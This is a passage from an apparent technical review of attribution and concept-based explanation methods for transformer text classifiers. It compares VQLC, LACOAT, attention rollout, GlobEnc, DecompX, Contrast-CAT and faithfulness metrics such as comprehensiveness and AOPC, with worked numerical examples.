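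### VQLC's change of measure

The removal test for VQLC, which learns a set of concept vectors for one layer, has had two versions. Both remove the concept by projection at the last layer and compare VQLC with LACOAT's clustering and with k-means. In the first version, from February 2026, Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original sentence vectors and measured how much its accuracy fell after removal. In the latest version, they measure the change in the model's own confidence and the share of its predictions that change. The latest version is clearly better because faithfulness is a property of how an explanation relates to the model, not to a probe trained to imitate it.

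The ranking of the methods changed between versions. In an earlier version, k-means caused the largest fall in probe accuracy in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, VQLC in five and LACOAT in none. In the latest version, VQLC changes the most predictions in six, k-means in four and LACOAT in two.

| Task | Method | First version: fall in probe accuracy | Latest version: predictions changed | Latest version: change in confidence |
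|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | LACOAT | 39.83% | 51.0% | 0.502 |
| Films | K-means | 40.42% | 51.9% | 0.508 |
| Films | VQLC | 21.10% | 48.0% | 0.495 |
| Toxicity | LACOAT | 15.79% | 50.6% | 0.480 |
| Toxicity | K-means | 37.39% | 54.3% | 0.482 |
| Toxicity | VQLC | 66.81% | 49.8% | 0.479 |
| News | LACOAT | 74.75% | 88.1% | 0.748 |
| News | K-means | 75.08% | 33.6% | 0.504 |
| News | VQLC | 48.92% | 87.9% | 0.749 |

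On toxicity, VQLC had a very large lead over LACOAT in the first version, but the two are almost equal in the latest one. The fall of 66.81% left the probe's accuracy well below 50%, so that lead came from reversing labels. On news, k-means ranked first in the first version and is last by a wide margin in the latest.

Part of the explanation is that a probe and a model can use different directions. Many boundaries separate two groups of vectors equally well, and a newly trained probe may use one that the model's output layer doesn't. Removing a direction can then disrupt the probe without affecting the model, or the reverse. The measures also count changes differently. In probe accuracy, a wrong answer that becomes right offsets a right one that becomes wrong, while the share of changed predictions includes both.

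Yu and colleagues also redesigned VQLC between the versions. The first version started VQLC's concept vectors from k-means centres, and the latest starts them from vectors that are far apart. The first version also reported the best of three runs for VQLC and k-means, which put LACOAT at a disadvantage because its clustering gives the same result every time. The latest reports averages with their spread. These changes can't explain all the differences between the versions' results, because LACOAT's own result on toxicity went from a modest fall in probe accuracy to changing half the predictions.

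For the two-label tasks, the latest rankings depend on very small differences, with BERT's confidence changing by between 0.479 and 0.508 for every method. A model that goes from near certainty to equal probabilities for both labels would lose about 0.50. With the four labels of AG News, it would lose about 0.75, and the values for VQLC and LACOAT are 0.749 and 0.748. Projection would produce values like these if it left the classifier with almost nothing to distinguish the labels.

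With two labels, an average loss of 0.50 could also mean that half the predictions had reversed with full confidence. The news results make this less likely, because if the 88% of predictions that changed had all moved to another label with full confidence, the loss would have been at least about 0.88. The smaller loss suggests that removing the concept left the model uncertain. As with LACOAT's subtraction, the concept was probably so close to the classification vector that removing it removed nearly all of the vector, and the three methods could then differ only slightly.

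The difference between BERT and RoBERTa also largely disappears at this layer. With VQLC, removing the concept changed 48.0% of BERT's predictions and 45.6% of RoBERTa's on films, and 87.9% and 87.5% on news. Removal had less effect on the models that generate text. On films, it changed 26.5% to 36.9% of Llama 2's predictions, depending on the method, and only 5.9% to 8.3% of Qwen's.

In the first version, Yu and colleagues doubted that a larger effect meant a better concept. They suggested that k-means places its centres in crowded parts of the space, where removing a direction has a large effect on the vector even if the direction corresponds to nothing meaningful. In one example from the sports news, the k-means concept consisted mainly of punctuation and function words. The VQLC tests compare the three methods only with one another, not with random directions or other concepts of the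 same class, so they can't separate the effect of a concept's content from the effect of the amount of the vector removed.

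## Whether a hidden representation still stands for its word

LACOAT and CLVQ-VAE both label a hidden representation with the word at its position, so users take the concept assigned to the vector at "captures" to be how the model represents "captures". But each vector also contains information from other words. The vector at "town", for example, might push the prediction towards "positive" because of information from "captures".

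### How a layer mixes tokens

Each BERT layer begins with attention. Its 12 heads each give every pair of positions a weight, and the weights for one receiving position add up to 1. Write *xⱼ* for the vector at position *j*, αᵢⱼ for the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *f* for a head's learned transformation. Position *i* receives the sum of α*ᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*) over all positions and heads. The residual connection then adds the position's old vector, and layer normalisation rescales the result:

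*x*̃*ᵢ* = LN(*xᵢ* + Σₕ Σⱼ α*ᵢⱼ*ʰ *f*ʰ(*xⱼ*)).

The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately, and a second residual connection and normalisation follow. The block can't move information between positions, but it can combine information that attention has already gathered at one position. For example, if the vector at "captures" contains information from "never", the block could combine the two into a representation of failure, which neither word expresses alone.

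The classification token starts with the same vector in every text, so all its information about a particular review arrives through attention. Information from "captures" can reach it directly, or indirectly through "town".

The residual connection slows this mixing. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of the attention step into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all other positions, and compared the lengths of the two parts. The other positions supplied 18.8% on average in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa. An estimate from attention weights alone would have been 97.1% and 95.8%. In BERT, the share ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens.

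Small losses add up over many layers. If a position kept 81.2% of its vector's content at every layer, about 19% of the original would remain after eight layers. This is only a rough guide, because vector lengths don't multiply the way shares do, and Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward block.

### Tracing a vector back to its token

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the result over the whole network. They ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase dataset through BERT without fine-tuning it. For each layer, they trained a linear map to recover the input embedding from the hidden representation at the same position, then checked whether the embedding in the sentence closest to the map's output was the right one. At the last layer it was right for 93% of tokens, while random guessing would be right for less than 2%.

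The embeddings include position as well as word identity, so the map might have recovered some tokens from their place in the sentence. Brunner and colleagues think this can't be the main explanation, because earlier research found that BERT loses much of its position information after layer 3.

A vector can be traceable to its word and still consist mostly of other things. Brunner and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly each input token affects each hidden representation. If *eⱼ* is the vector at position *j* of some layer and *xᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*, the token's share is

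*cᵢⱼ* = ‖∂*eⱼ*/∂*xᵢ*‖ / Σₖ ‖∂*eⱼ*/∂*xₖ*‖.

The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Even 10.7% is about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share. Another token had a larger share in 18% of cases at layer 6 and in 30% of cases in the last two layers.

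The drop to 30.6% after one layer looks hard to reconcile with the finding that other positions supply under a fifth of the vector. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measure contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues added up the contributions of the other positions before measuring their length, so contributions in opposite directions cancelled. Brunner and colleagues measured each token's effect separately and then added up the sizes. Their gradients also include the feed-forward block and a token's effect on the attention weights.

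At the last layer, the linear map failed to recover the original word for only 7% of tokens, but for 30%, another token contributed more to the vector than the original word did. At least 23% of tokens were therefore recoverable despite a stronger contribution from another token. Recovering "town" from a vector is weak evidence that "town" supplied the rest of the vector's content.

A fine-tuned classifier may preserve less information about individual words than pre-trained BERT does. BERT learns to keep track of words because it is pre-trained to predict them, but sentiment training gives it no such reason to. Durrani and colleagues found that fine-tuning replaced most of the original groups of vectors in the upper layers, so the 93% may not carry over to the models that LACOAT explains.

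*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) makes the smallest possible one-token changes to 500 sentences and measures how far BERT's hidden states move. The average distance grows with depth, except at the last layer. We would expect this if a word's influence spreads to other positions, but the distance alone doesn't show which positions moved.

### Information stored at another word

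Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes on BERT's averaged token vectors. One task was to detect whether someone had swapped the two halves of a sentence, as in "I cut myself and the glass broke" for "the glass broke and I cut myself". The words "and" and "but" had some of the highest saliency scores. When Mohebbi and colleagues compared each sentence's token vectors before and after the swap, they found that the vector of "and" or "but" changed considerably, while those of the other words hardly changed.

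The word "and" is the same in both versions and doesn't indicate which event came first, but BERT's vector at that position still contains information about the odd order. A concept built from such vectors could separate normal from swapped sentences, but a user who saw "and" marked as salient would learn very little about the cause.

Sentence length is a similar case. The upper layers store it mostly at the separator and the full stop, and the probe's accuracy fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last. In another task, the word ending "-s", a single token in BERT's vocabulary, formed two clusters after the first layers, one for plural nouns and one for present-tense verbs. The token was identical in both, so the context determined which cluster the vector joined.

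The information is sometimes where a reader would look for it. When Mohebbi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, those words' saliency scores rose sharply, and their attention patterns changed more than those of the surrounding words.

As a check, the researchers retrained the probes on 10% of the data. The new saliency scores had an average rank correlation with the old ones of 0.54 to 0.79, depending on the task. This makes it less likely that the patterns are artifacts of the probes, but it doesn't test whether BERT would use the information in its own predictions.

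### Attention rollout

If a word's influence can travel through other positions, an explanation has to follow it back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this with attention weights. Let *A*ₗ be the table of weights at layer *l*, averaged over the heads. Rollout gives half the total to the residual connection, which the identity matrix *I* represents, and multiplies the tables:

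*Â*ₗ = 0.5*A*ₗ + 0.5*I*,  *R* = *Â*_L · … · *Â*₂ · *Â*₁.

The row of *R* for the classification token contains each input token's share. As an example, the table gives the weights for a two-layer network and a three-token text after adding the residual connection. Each row adds up to 1.

| Receiving position | From classification token | From "captures" | From "town" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
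| Layer 1, "captures" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "town" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Information from "captures" can reach the classification token by three paths. It can move there in layer 1 and stay (0.60 · 0.10 = 0.06), stay at its own position until layer 2 (0.10 · 0.80 = 0.08), or go through the position of "town" (0.30 · 0.40 = 0.12). The total is 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.235 for "town" and 0.505 for the classification token itself.

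In layer 2, the classification token takes three times as much from the position of "town" as from that of "captures", yet "captures" contributes more overall. Almost half of its contribution passes through the position of "town". A saliency score computed between the two layers would count that part toward the vector at "town", and the agreement check would then look up the concept of that vector.

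Which of the two words ranks first depends on giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a position keeps much more than half of its own representation. If the residual connection gets a weight of 0.8 and attention gets 0.2, "town" ranks first again, at 0.134 to 0.090.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared this ranking with the one given by attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a sentiment model, a smaller version of BERT, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13. They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. *Transformer Interpretability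 Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema had no benchmark in which the correct relevance was known independently of the model.

Attention weights have a further problem in long texts. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, which is 64 in BERT, many different sets of weights produce the same output, so part of each weight has no effect on it. A film-review sentence of 25 tokens is too short for the proof to apply, but a full review is usually long enough.

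### GlobEnc

A large attention weight on a very short vector contributes little. Norm-based analysis therefore measures the length of the weighted vector, ‖Σₕ α*ᵢⱼ*ʰ *f*ʰ(*xⱼ*)‖, instead of the weight. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extended this measure to include both residual connections and both normalisations in a layer, then combined the layers by rollout. They left out the direct effect of the feed-forward block because the block is nonlinear.

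The scores were tested by comparing each token ranking with the ranking from gradient-times-input. The table gives average rank correlations for fine-tuned BERT.

| Scores combined by rollout | Film reviews | MNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
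| The same with first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first normalisation made the description of the layer more complete but ruined the result. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have extreme multipliers in a few dimensions and that these multipliers counteract each other, so an analysis that includes only one normalisation is misleading.

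These correlations show that GlobEnc and gradient-times-input rank tokens similarly. Since gradient-times-input is itself an attribution method, both could be wrong about the same words.

GlobEnc's maps also suggest how information about the label reaches the classification token. In "a deep and meaningful film", the classification token's representation came mostly from itself in the first few layers, and the share from "meaningful" grew in the deeper ones. Other positions also drew heavily on the sentiment words.

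### DecompX

Rollout reduces each contribution to a single number before passing it on, which loses the contribution's direction. Suppose two words contribute (3, 1) and (−3, 1) to a position. Both vectors have the same length, so rollout treats them alike. But if the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the words contribute 3 and −3, which cancel out.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the vectors. At every layer *l* they write the hidden representation at position *i* as a sum with one part for each input token *k*:

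*xᵢ*ˡ = Σₖ *xᵢ*₍ₖ₎ˡ.

They pass every part through attention, the residual connections and the normalisations. For the feed-forward block, they replace the activation function *a*(*z*) with a straight line through the origin whose slope is *a*(*z*)/*z*, so the parts still add up to the true output. They treat the classifier at the top the same way, which gives each token a positive or negative contribution to each label's score. These contributions add up to the score.

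Credit scores can add up to the exact total and still be divided wrongly between words. For example, the ReLU activation function returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two words contribute 1 and −2, the input is −1 and the output is 0. The slope is also 0, so both words get zero credit, although removing the second would raise the output to 1. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can give too little credit to a word that mainly changes which tokens the others attend to.

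Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by masking the tokens with the highest scores and measuring how far the predicted label's probability fell. The table gives the average fall for BERT on four tasks, including QNLI, where the model predicts whether a sentence answers a question. ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), also uses rollout but scores each contribution by its distance from the attention block's output.

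| Method | Film reviews | MNLI | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

GlobEnc and gradient-times-input score almost the same on film reviews, and DecompX does twice as well as either. GlobEnc's high correlation with gradient-times-input therefore showed that it resembled a method that could be improved considerably.

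The comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. Modarressi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, or about 10 steps, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20. They also scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, which discards the sign. Masking the top tokens then removes some words that count against the label, while DecompX can leave those in place. Consistent with this, removing the classifier from DecompX, which forces it to use lengths too, hurt its results more than removing the feed-forward blocks. Even without the classifier, DecompX did better than GlobEnc, so keeping the vectors separate also helps.

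### Projecting layer saliency onto words

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, start from saliency at a hidden layer, as LACOAT does. They argue that later layers give clearer explanations because they contain more information about the task and less about grammar and word order. To return from a hidden layer to the words, they use the part of the pre-trained model that predicts masked words. It turns each hidden representation into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and they keep only the words that occur in the text. If *aⱼ* is the gradient-times-input score at position *j* and *Dᵢⱼ* is the probability that the vector there stands for word *i*, the word's score is

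*sᵢ* = max(0, Σⱼ *Dᵢⱼ aⱼ*).

Suppose the vector at "town" has a saliency of 0.5, and the word predictor gives "town" a probability of 0.6 and "captures" 0.1. That position then adds 0.30 to the score for "town" and 0.05 to the score for "captures".

The method assumes that a word predictor trained only on last-layer vectors also works at lower layers and after fine-tuning. Hou and Castanon defend this assumption by saying that fine-tuning changes the weights very little, but Durrani and colleagues found that fine-tuning substantially reorganised the upper layers. A more basic difficulty is that *Dᵢⱼ* measures which word a vector resembles, and Brunner and colleagues showed that a vector can be recognisable as one word when another has affected it more. If "town" is still readable at its position, the method credits "town" with a contribution that may have come from "captures".

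The experiments still give some support for using hidden layers. Hou and Castanon started from fully masked film reviews, revealed the highest-scoring words first and measured RoBERTa's accuracy as words were revealed. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.867 for saliency at layer 7, 0.797 for saliency at layer 0 and 0.748 for a random order. Integrated gradients scored 0.804 but were applied to a larger version of RoBERTa, so layer 0 is the more informative comparison. On AG News, integrated gradients scored slightly higher than the best layer, layer 6 (0.897 against 0.895).

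The method appears to work better in the middle of the network than at its end, since layer 8 did worse than layer 7 on film reviews (0.836). It could hardly work at layer 12, because all the saliency is on the classification token and the word predictor would have to translate that one vector into words.

In their other test, they counted how many top-scoring words were important for more than one label. Their method produced far fewer of these words than competing methods did, which they take as a sign of clearer explanations. But some words should be important for both labels. "Never" can turn praise into complaint or the reverse, so a method that leaves it out gives a tidier but less accurate list.

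### Newer encoders

ModernBERT changes several operations that GlobEnc and DecompX decompose. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which applies the design to Icelandic, lists normalisation before each block instead of after it, no bias terms, and a different feed-forward block called GeGLU. Removing the bias terms makes decomposition easier, because DecompX needed an extra rule to divide them among the tokens. But GeGLU makes it harder because it multiplies two transformed copies of a vector. If each copy is a sum over tokens, the product includes terms that belong to two tokens at once.

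ModernBERT also restricts mixing between positions. Every third layer is global, so each position can draw on all the others, but in the remaining layers each position can draw only on the 64 tokens to either side. This makes no difference to a short film review. In a long document, distant words can influence each other directly only in the global layers, so tracing a vector to its sources means treating the two kinds of layer separately.

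*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a ModernBERT classifier that chooses between several described options. The study blocks, removes or replaces the links between particular kinds of token, such as an option's description and the marker whose vector gives that option its score. This intervenes on the paths that rollout only estimates. The architecture also has two extra layers above the encoder that mix all positions again before the classifier reads the markers. Ordinary words can therefore have non-zero saliency at the encoder's last layer, unlike in the sentiment models of Yu and colleagues.

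Researchers have also applied tracing to models that generate text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces the direction of the correct answer back through Llama 3.1 to the input, with rollout and integrated gradients as baselines. Its tests include film reviews, but each token in Llama 3.1 can draw only on earlier ones, so the results may not hold for encoders.

### A salient vector in a class-labelled concept

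Suppose the saliency rule selects the vector at "town" in RoBERTa's layer 8, and 95% of the vectors in its concept come from positive reviews. The class can be read from that vector, and if the attribution is right, the vector also contributed to the prediction. This doesn't show that RoBERTa treats "town" as a positive word. In Garg and colleagues' example, the layer-8 concept of "entertainment" changed with the label of the review, which shows how much a word's concept can depend on the surrounding text.

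A hidden vector is most likely to stand for its word in the lowest layers, where few concepts have a label. Labelled concepts become common in higher layers, where the vector is a less reliable guide to its word. The evidence on how well vectors reflect their words comes from BERT before fine-tuning.

A researcher can look for the source by changing the words. If replacing "town" with "city" leaves the vector in a positive concept, while replacing "captures" with "mangles" moves it to a negative one, the verb supplied the class. DecompX offers an estimate without altering the text. Let *d* be the mean of the positive concept minus the mean of a negative one. The vector's position along this direction divides among the input words:

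*d* · *xᵢ*ˡ = Σₖ *d* · *xᵢ*₍ₖ₎ˡ.

If "captures" contributes 6 of a total of 10 and "town" contributes 1, the explanation should list "captures" as the main source and "town" as the position that stored its influence.

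## What the findings mean for attribution methods

LACOAT looks up the concept of whichever token the attribution method selects. If that token is the wrong one, the explanation is wrong too, however good the clusters are. The classifier that assigns BERT's layer-8 vectors to concepts is right about 93% of the time. If integrated gradients found the most influential token in 80% of reviews, and the two kinds of error were independent, LACOAT would show the right concept for the right token in about 75% of reviews. Nobody knows how often integrated gradients actually finds that token, and the agreement check can't measure it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their concept explanations for programming code inherit the limitations of attribution methods, particularly a tendency to focus on syntactic tokens.

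### The right word in the wrong sense

A list of words can fail to explain a prediction even when it contains the right ones. Yu and colleagues describe a negative review that contained the phrase "laughing stock" and that BERT labelled positive. They used TextAttack, a program that searches for small changes to a text that alter the prediction, and found that replacing "laughing" with "kidding" changed the label to negative. They suspect that the model had not learned what "laughing stock" means. A saliency map that marked "laughing" would have identified a word that mattered, but the user would still have had to guess that the model had probably taken it as a sign of fun.

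LACOAT's last-layer explanation doesn't establish the sense of "laughing" either. The salient vector at that layer belongs to the classification token, so the concept consists of other whole reviews. These were a mixture of praise and complaint for the original text, and all critical for the altered text. This is a useful warning about the prediction, but a user would need the concept of the "laughing" vector at a lower layer to see how BERT grouped the word itself.

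Concepts can also reveal differences between models that a list of words would miss. Yu and colleagues gave XLM-R and RoBERTa the same input, and both predicted the correct label. XLM-R's concept was large and varied, with many words from finance and economics, while RoBERTa's was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement.

An explanation that names both a word and a concept contains two claims that need separate tests. Researchers can test the claim about the concept by removing the concept's vector, and test the claim about the word directly by removing the word.

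### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measures in 2020 for ERASER, a benchmark that also supplied the film reviews for LACOAT. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give the formulas. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a label for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*),

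sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because the important words alone should produce nearly the same probability. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower score means the words are more sufficient.

The table applies both measures to "The film captures the grief of a small town", with invented probabilities of the label "positive".

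| Selected word | Full text | Without the word | Only the word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "captures" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "town" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Both measures favour "captures", but they can disagree. If the sentence began "The film captures and conveys", removing "captures" might lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, because "conveys" would remain. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.01, although "captures" alone would still produce a probability of 0.85. A word can therefore have a low comprehensiveness score because the text contains a substitute for it, not because the model didn't use it.

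The choice of label matters when the prediction is wrong. Kamp and colleagues describe the change in the probability of the correct label, but an explanation of a model's mistake has to use the probability of the label it predicted as *p*.

Most explanations rank all the words instead of selecting a few. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, use a measure called AOPC, which removes the top *k*% of tokens from each of *N* texts and averages the fall in probability:

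AOPC(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *ỹᵢ*).

Here *yᵢ* is the probability before removal and *ỹᵢ* is the probability after it. They calculate this for nine values of *k*, from 10 to 90, and take the area under the curve, which amounts to measuring comprehensiveness at nine lengths. They also remove the least relevant tokens first, which resembles sufficiency because the most relevant tokens stay in place.

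### Unfamiliar texts

Deleting a word, like masking it, may lower the probability only because the resulting input is unfamiliar. Deleting "captures" can leave "The film the grief of a small town", which a critic would not write. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because a review containing only the word "captures" is even further from the training data.

Madsen and colleagues make the same objection to replacing tokens with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks. They also point out that gradients don't avoid the difficulty, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while users usually want to know the effect of removing a word. The two effects agree only if the model is roughly linear in between.

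One remedy is to replace the word instead of deleting it, which keeps the sentence grammatical. A researcher could substitute "shows", "explores" and "mentions" for "captures" and average the results. But the result depends on the substitutes. "Mangles" would probably lower the probability much more than "shows", because it adds a complaint as well as removing the praise.

Another remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a text-generating model from the company Guide Labs. During training, the program masks each token with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the model learns from texts with anything from none to all of their words missing. Masking a word afterwards then produces input similar to the training data. The company reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized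 models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also cite earlier work that applied masking during fine-tuning, which would take less computation for a BERT classifier.

Training with masks helps only people who can choose how to train the model. Retraining a classifier that is already in use produces a different classifier. Madsen and colleagues warn that two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input, so an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original.

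### Scores from different models

Comprehensiveness and AOPC can compare two attribution methods on one model, but comparing models is risky because both metrics depend on how confident each model is. Suppose a classifier's "positive" score exceeds its "negative" score by 3 for the full review and by 1 without "captures". The probability of "positive" falls from 0.953 to 0.731, so comprehensiveness is 0.22. Doubling all the class scores produces a classifier that gives every text the same label, and "captures" still accounts for two-thirds of the margin. But the probability now falls only from 0.998 to 0.881, so comprehensiveness is 0.12.

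The word has the same relative importance in the second model, but its comprehensiveness score is only about half as large. A researcher who compared the two scores might conclude that the attribution method was less faithful for the second model. Edin and colleagues' normalised AOPC corrects for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could give for that model and text.

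Han and colleagues also report the average of log(*ỹᵢ*/*yᵢ*), which they call log-odds. This measure depends heavily on probabilities close to zero. If removal lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05, the fall is 0.90 and the logarithm is −2.9. If it lowers the probability to 0.005, the fall is only slightly larger, at 0.945, but the logarithm is −5.2. A few texts on which the classifier becomes very certain of the opposite label can therefore dominate the average.

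### Contrast-CAT

Contrast-CAT is an attribution method that tries to ignore whatever a vector has in common with texts of other classes. For token *i*, it computes

score of token *i* = Σ*ₗ aᵢ*ˡ Σ*ₖ* (∂*F*/∂*hᵢₖ*ˡ) · (*hᵢₖ*ˡ − *rᵢₖ*ˡ),

where *aᵢ*ˡ is the average attention to the token at layer *l*, *h* is its vector and *r* is a vector from a reference text. The reference has to be a training text to which the model gives a score below 0.001 for the predicted class.

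For example, suppose the vector for "captures" is (4, 1), the gradient is (0.5, 1), and the first number in the vector is about 4 in all reviews. Gradient-times-input gives 2 + 1 = 3, and 2 of that 3 comes from the part that all reviews share. If the reference vector from a negative review is (4, −1), the difference is (0, 2). Multiplying the gradient by this difference gives 0 + 2 = 2, all of it from the part that distinguishes the reviews. The lower layers contribute to an ordinary word's score, but layer 12 does not because the gradient there is zero.

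Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT with BERT on four sets of reviews, using 2,000 random test texts from each set except the smallest, which they used whole. They compared it with eleven other methods, including attention rollout. Contrast-CAT ranked first on every dataset, whether they removed the most or the least relevant tokens first. With the most relevant first, its area under the AOPC curve was on average 1.30 times that of the next best method, and its log-odds result was 2.25 times as strong. With the least relevant first, the ratios were 1.34 and 1.03.

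The method has an advantage over the others in this test because Han and colleagues select its scores with one removal test and evaluate them with another. The method computes a separate set of scores for each of 30 reference texts per class. It then removes the top tokens of each set one by one and measures how far the predicted probability falls. It keeps only the sets whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, or about five of the 30 if the falls follow a bell curve, and averages them to produce the final explanation.

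Selecting scores this way is legitimate because it uses the model's behaviour to find words whose removal matters. But the selection makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from subtracting the reference. A fairer comparison would give each competing method 30 slightly different sets of scores and the same filter. Han and colleagues do provide some evidence that the subtraction itself helps. References from the same class as the text gave the worst results, random references did better, and references from a different class did best.

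The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients and DecompX. DecompX beat integrated gradients by a wide margin when Modarressi and colleagues masked the top tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether LACOAT would improve if it switched to Contrast-CAT.

### Preferences for positions and words

Attribution methods may favour certain positions or words regardless of what the model uses. Kamp and colleagues tested for this bias with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated three datasets, each with 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The first used only full stops and commas, the second used "table", "the" and full stops, and the third used 20 different punctuation marks. They labelled the sequences at random and fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT ten times each. The classifiers performed at about chance level, as expected.

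Six attribution methods scored the tokens in every test sequence. If there is no signal to find, each method's highest-scoring token should fall about equally often at each of the 20 positions. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far the results depart from this even spread. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives the average distance over the three datasets.

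| Method | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Word: BERT | Word: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

SHAP and LIME estimate a token's importance by changing the input many times. LACOAT's formula for integrated gradients already multiplies by the input, so the last row is probably the closest match to that formula.

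Plain gradients were the most biased toward position, and with ModernBERT they often ranked the first token highest. The newer encoder did better on position but worse on words, so a more recent model doesn't necessarily give cleaner attributions.

A preference can come from the model as well as from the method. If a classifier's output always depended slightly on the first token, the classifier would still perform at chance on random labels, and a method that marked that token would be correct. Kamp and colleagues therefore compared the methods with one another on the same models. The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for words. They cautiously suggest that an outlying method is more likely to be unreliable. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, though, because if five methods are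 close to an even spread, a sixth that is far from it must also be far from them.

The random data may exaggerate the problem. On the punctuation dataset, removing the top token changed the average probability by at most 0.01, so the methods were ranking near-zero effects. A strong signal could easily outweigh a small positional preference. Kamp and colleagues' second experiment used a task with such signals, recognising causal statements. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders. If one sentence had the strongest signal, it should have received the top score equally often in each position.

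Both encoders scored above 0.98 on this task, and the preferences were smaller. BERT's attributions still leaned towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts, which had no causal phrase to find. LIME with BERT mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases", while integrated gradients with ModernBERT selected a mixture that included punctuation, articles and topic words such as "climate".

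The agreement check would probably not detect a method's bias toward certain word positions. In the upper layers of the sentiment models, even a random word often belongs to a concept with the predicted label, so a method that always chose the last word of a review could still score highly.

### Agreement without causal effect

When several attribution methods mark the same token, their agreement may not confirm that the token matters. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested this kind of agreement on GPT-2 Small, a text-generating model, using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of words. The autoencoder described each layer-7 vector with 32,768 features, and a small probe used them to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences. SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient-times-input then scored each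 feature's contribution to the probe's output.

To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one feature at a time, ran the rest of GPT-2, and recorded how much the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word changed. On 116 features, using a probe with one hidden layer, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the causal effect and −0.16 to −0.03 with its direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for an intervention.

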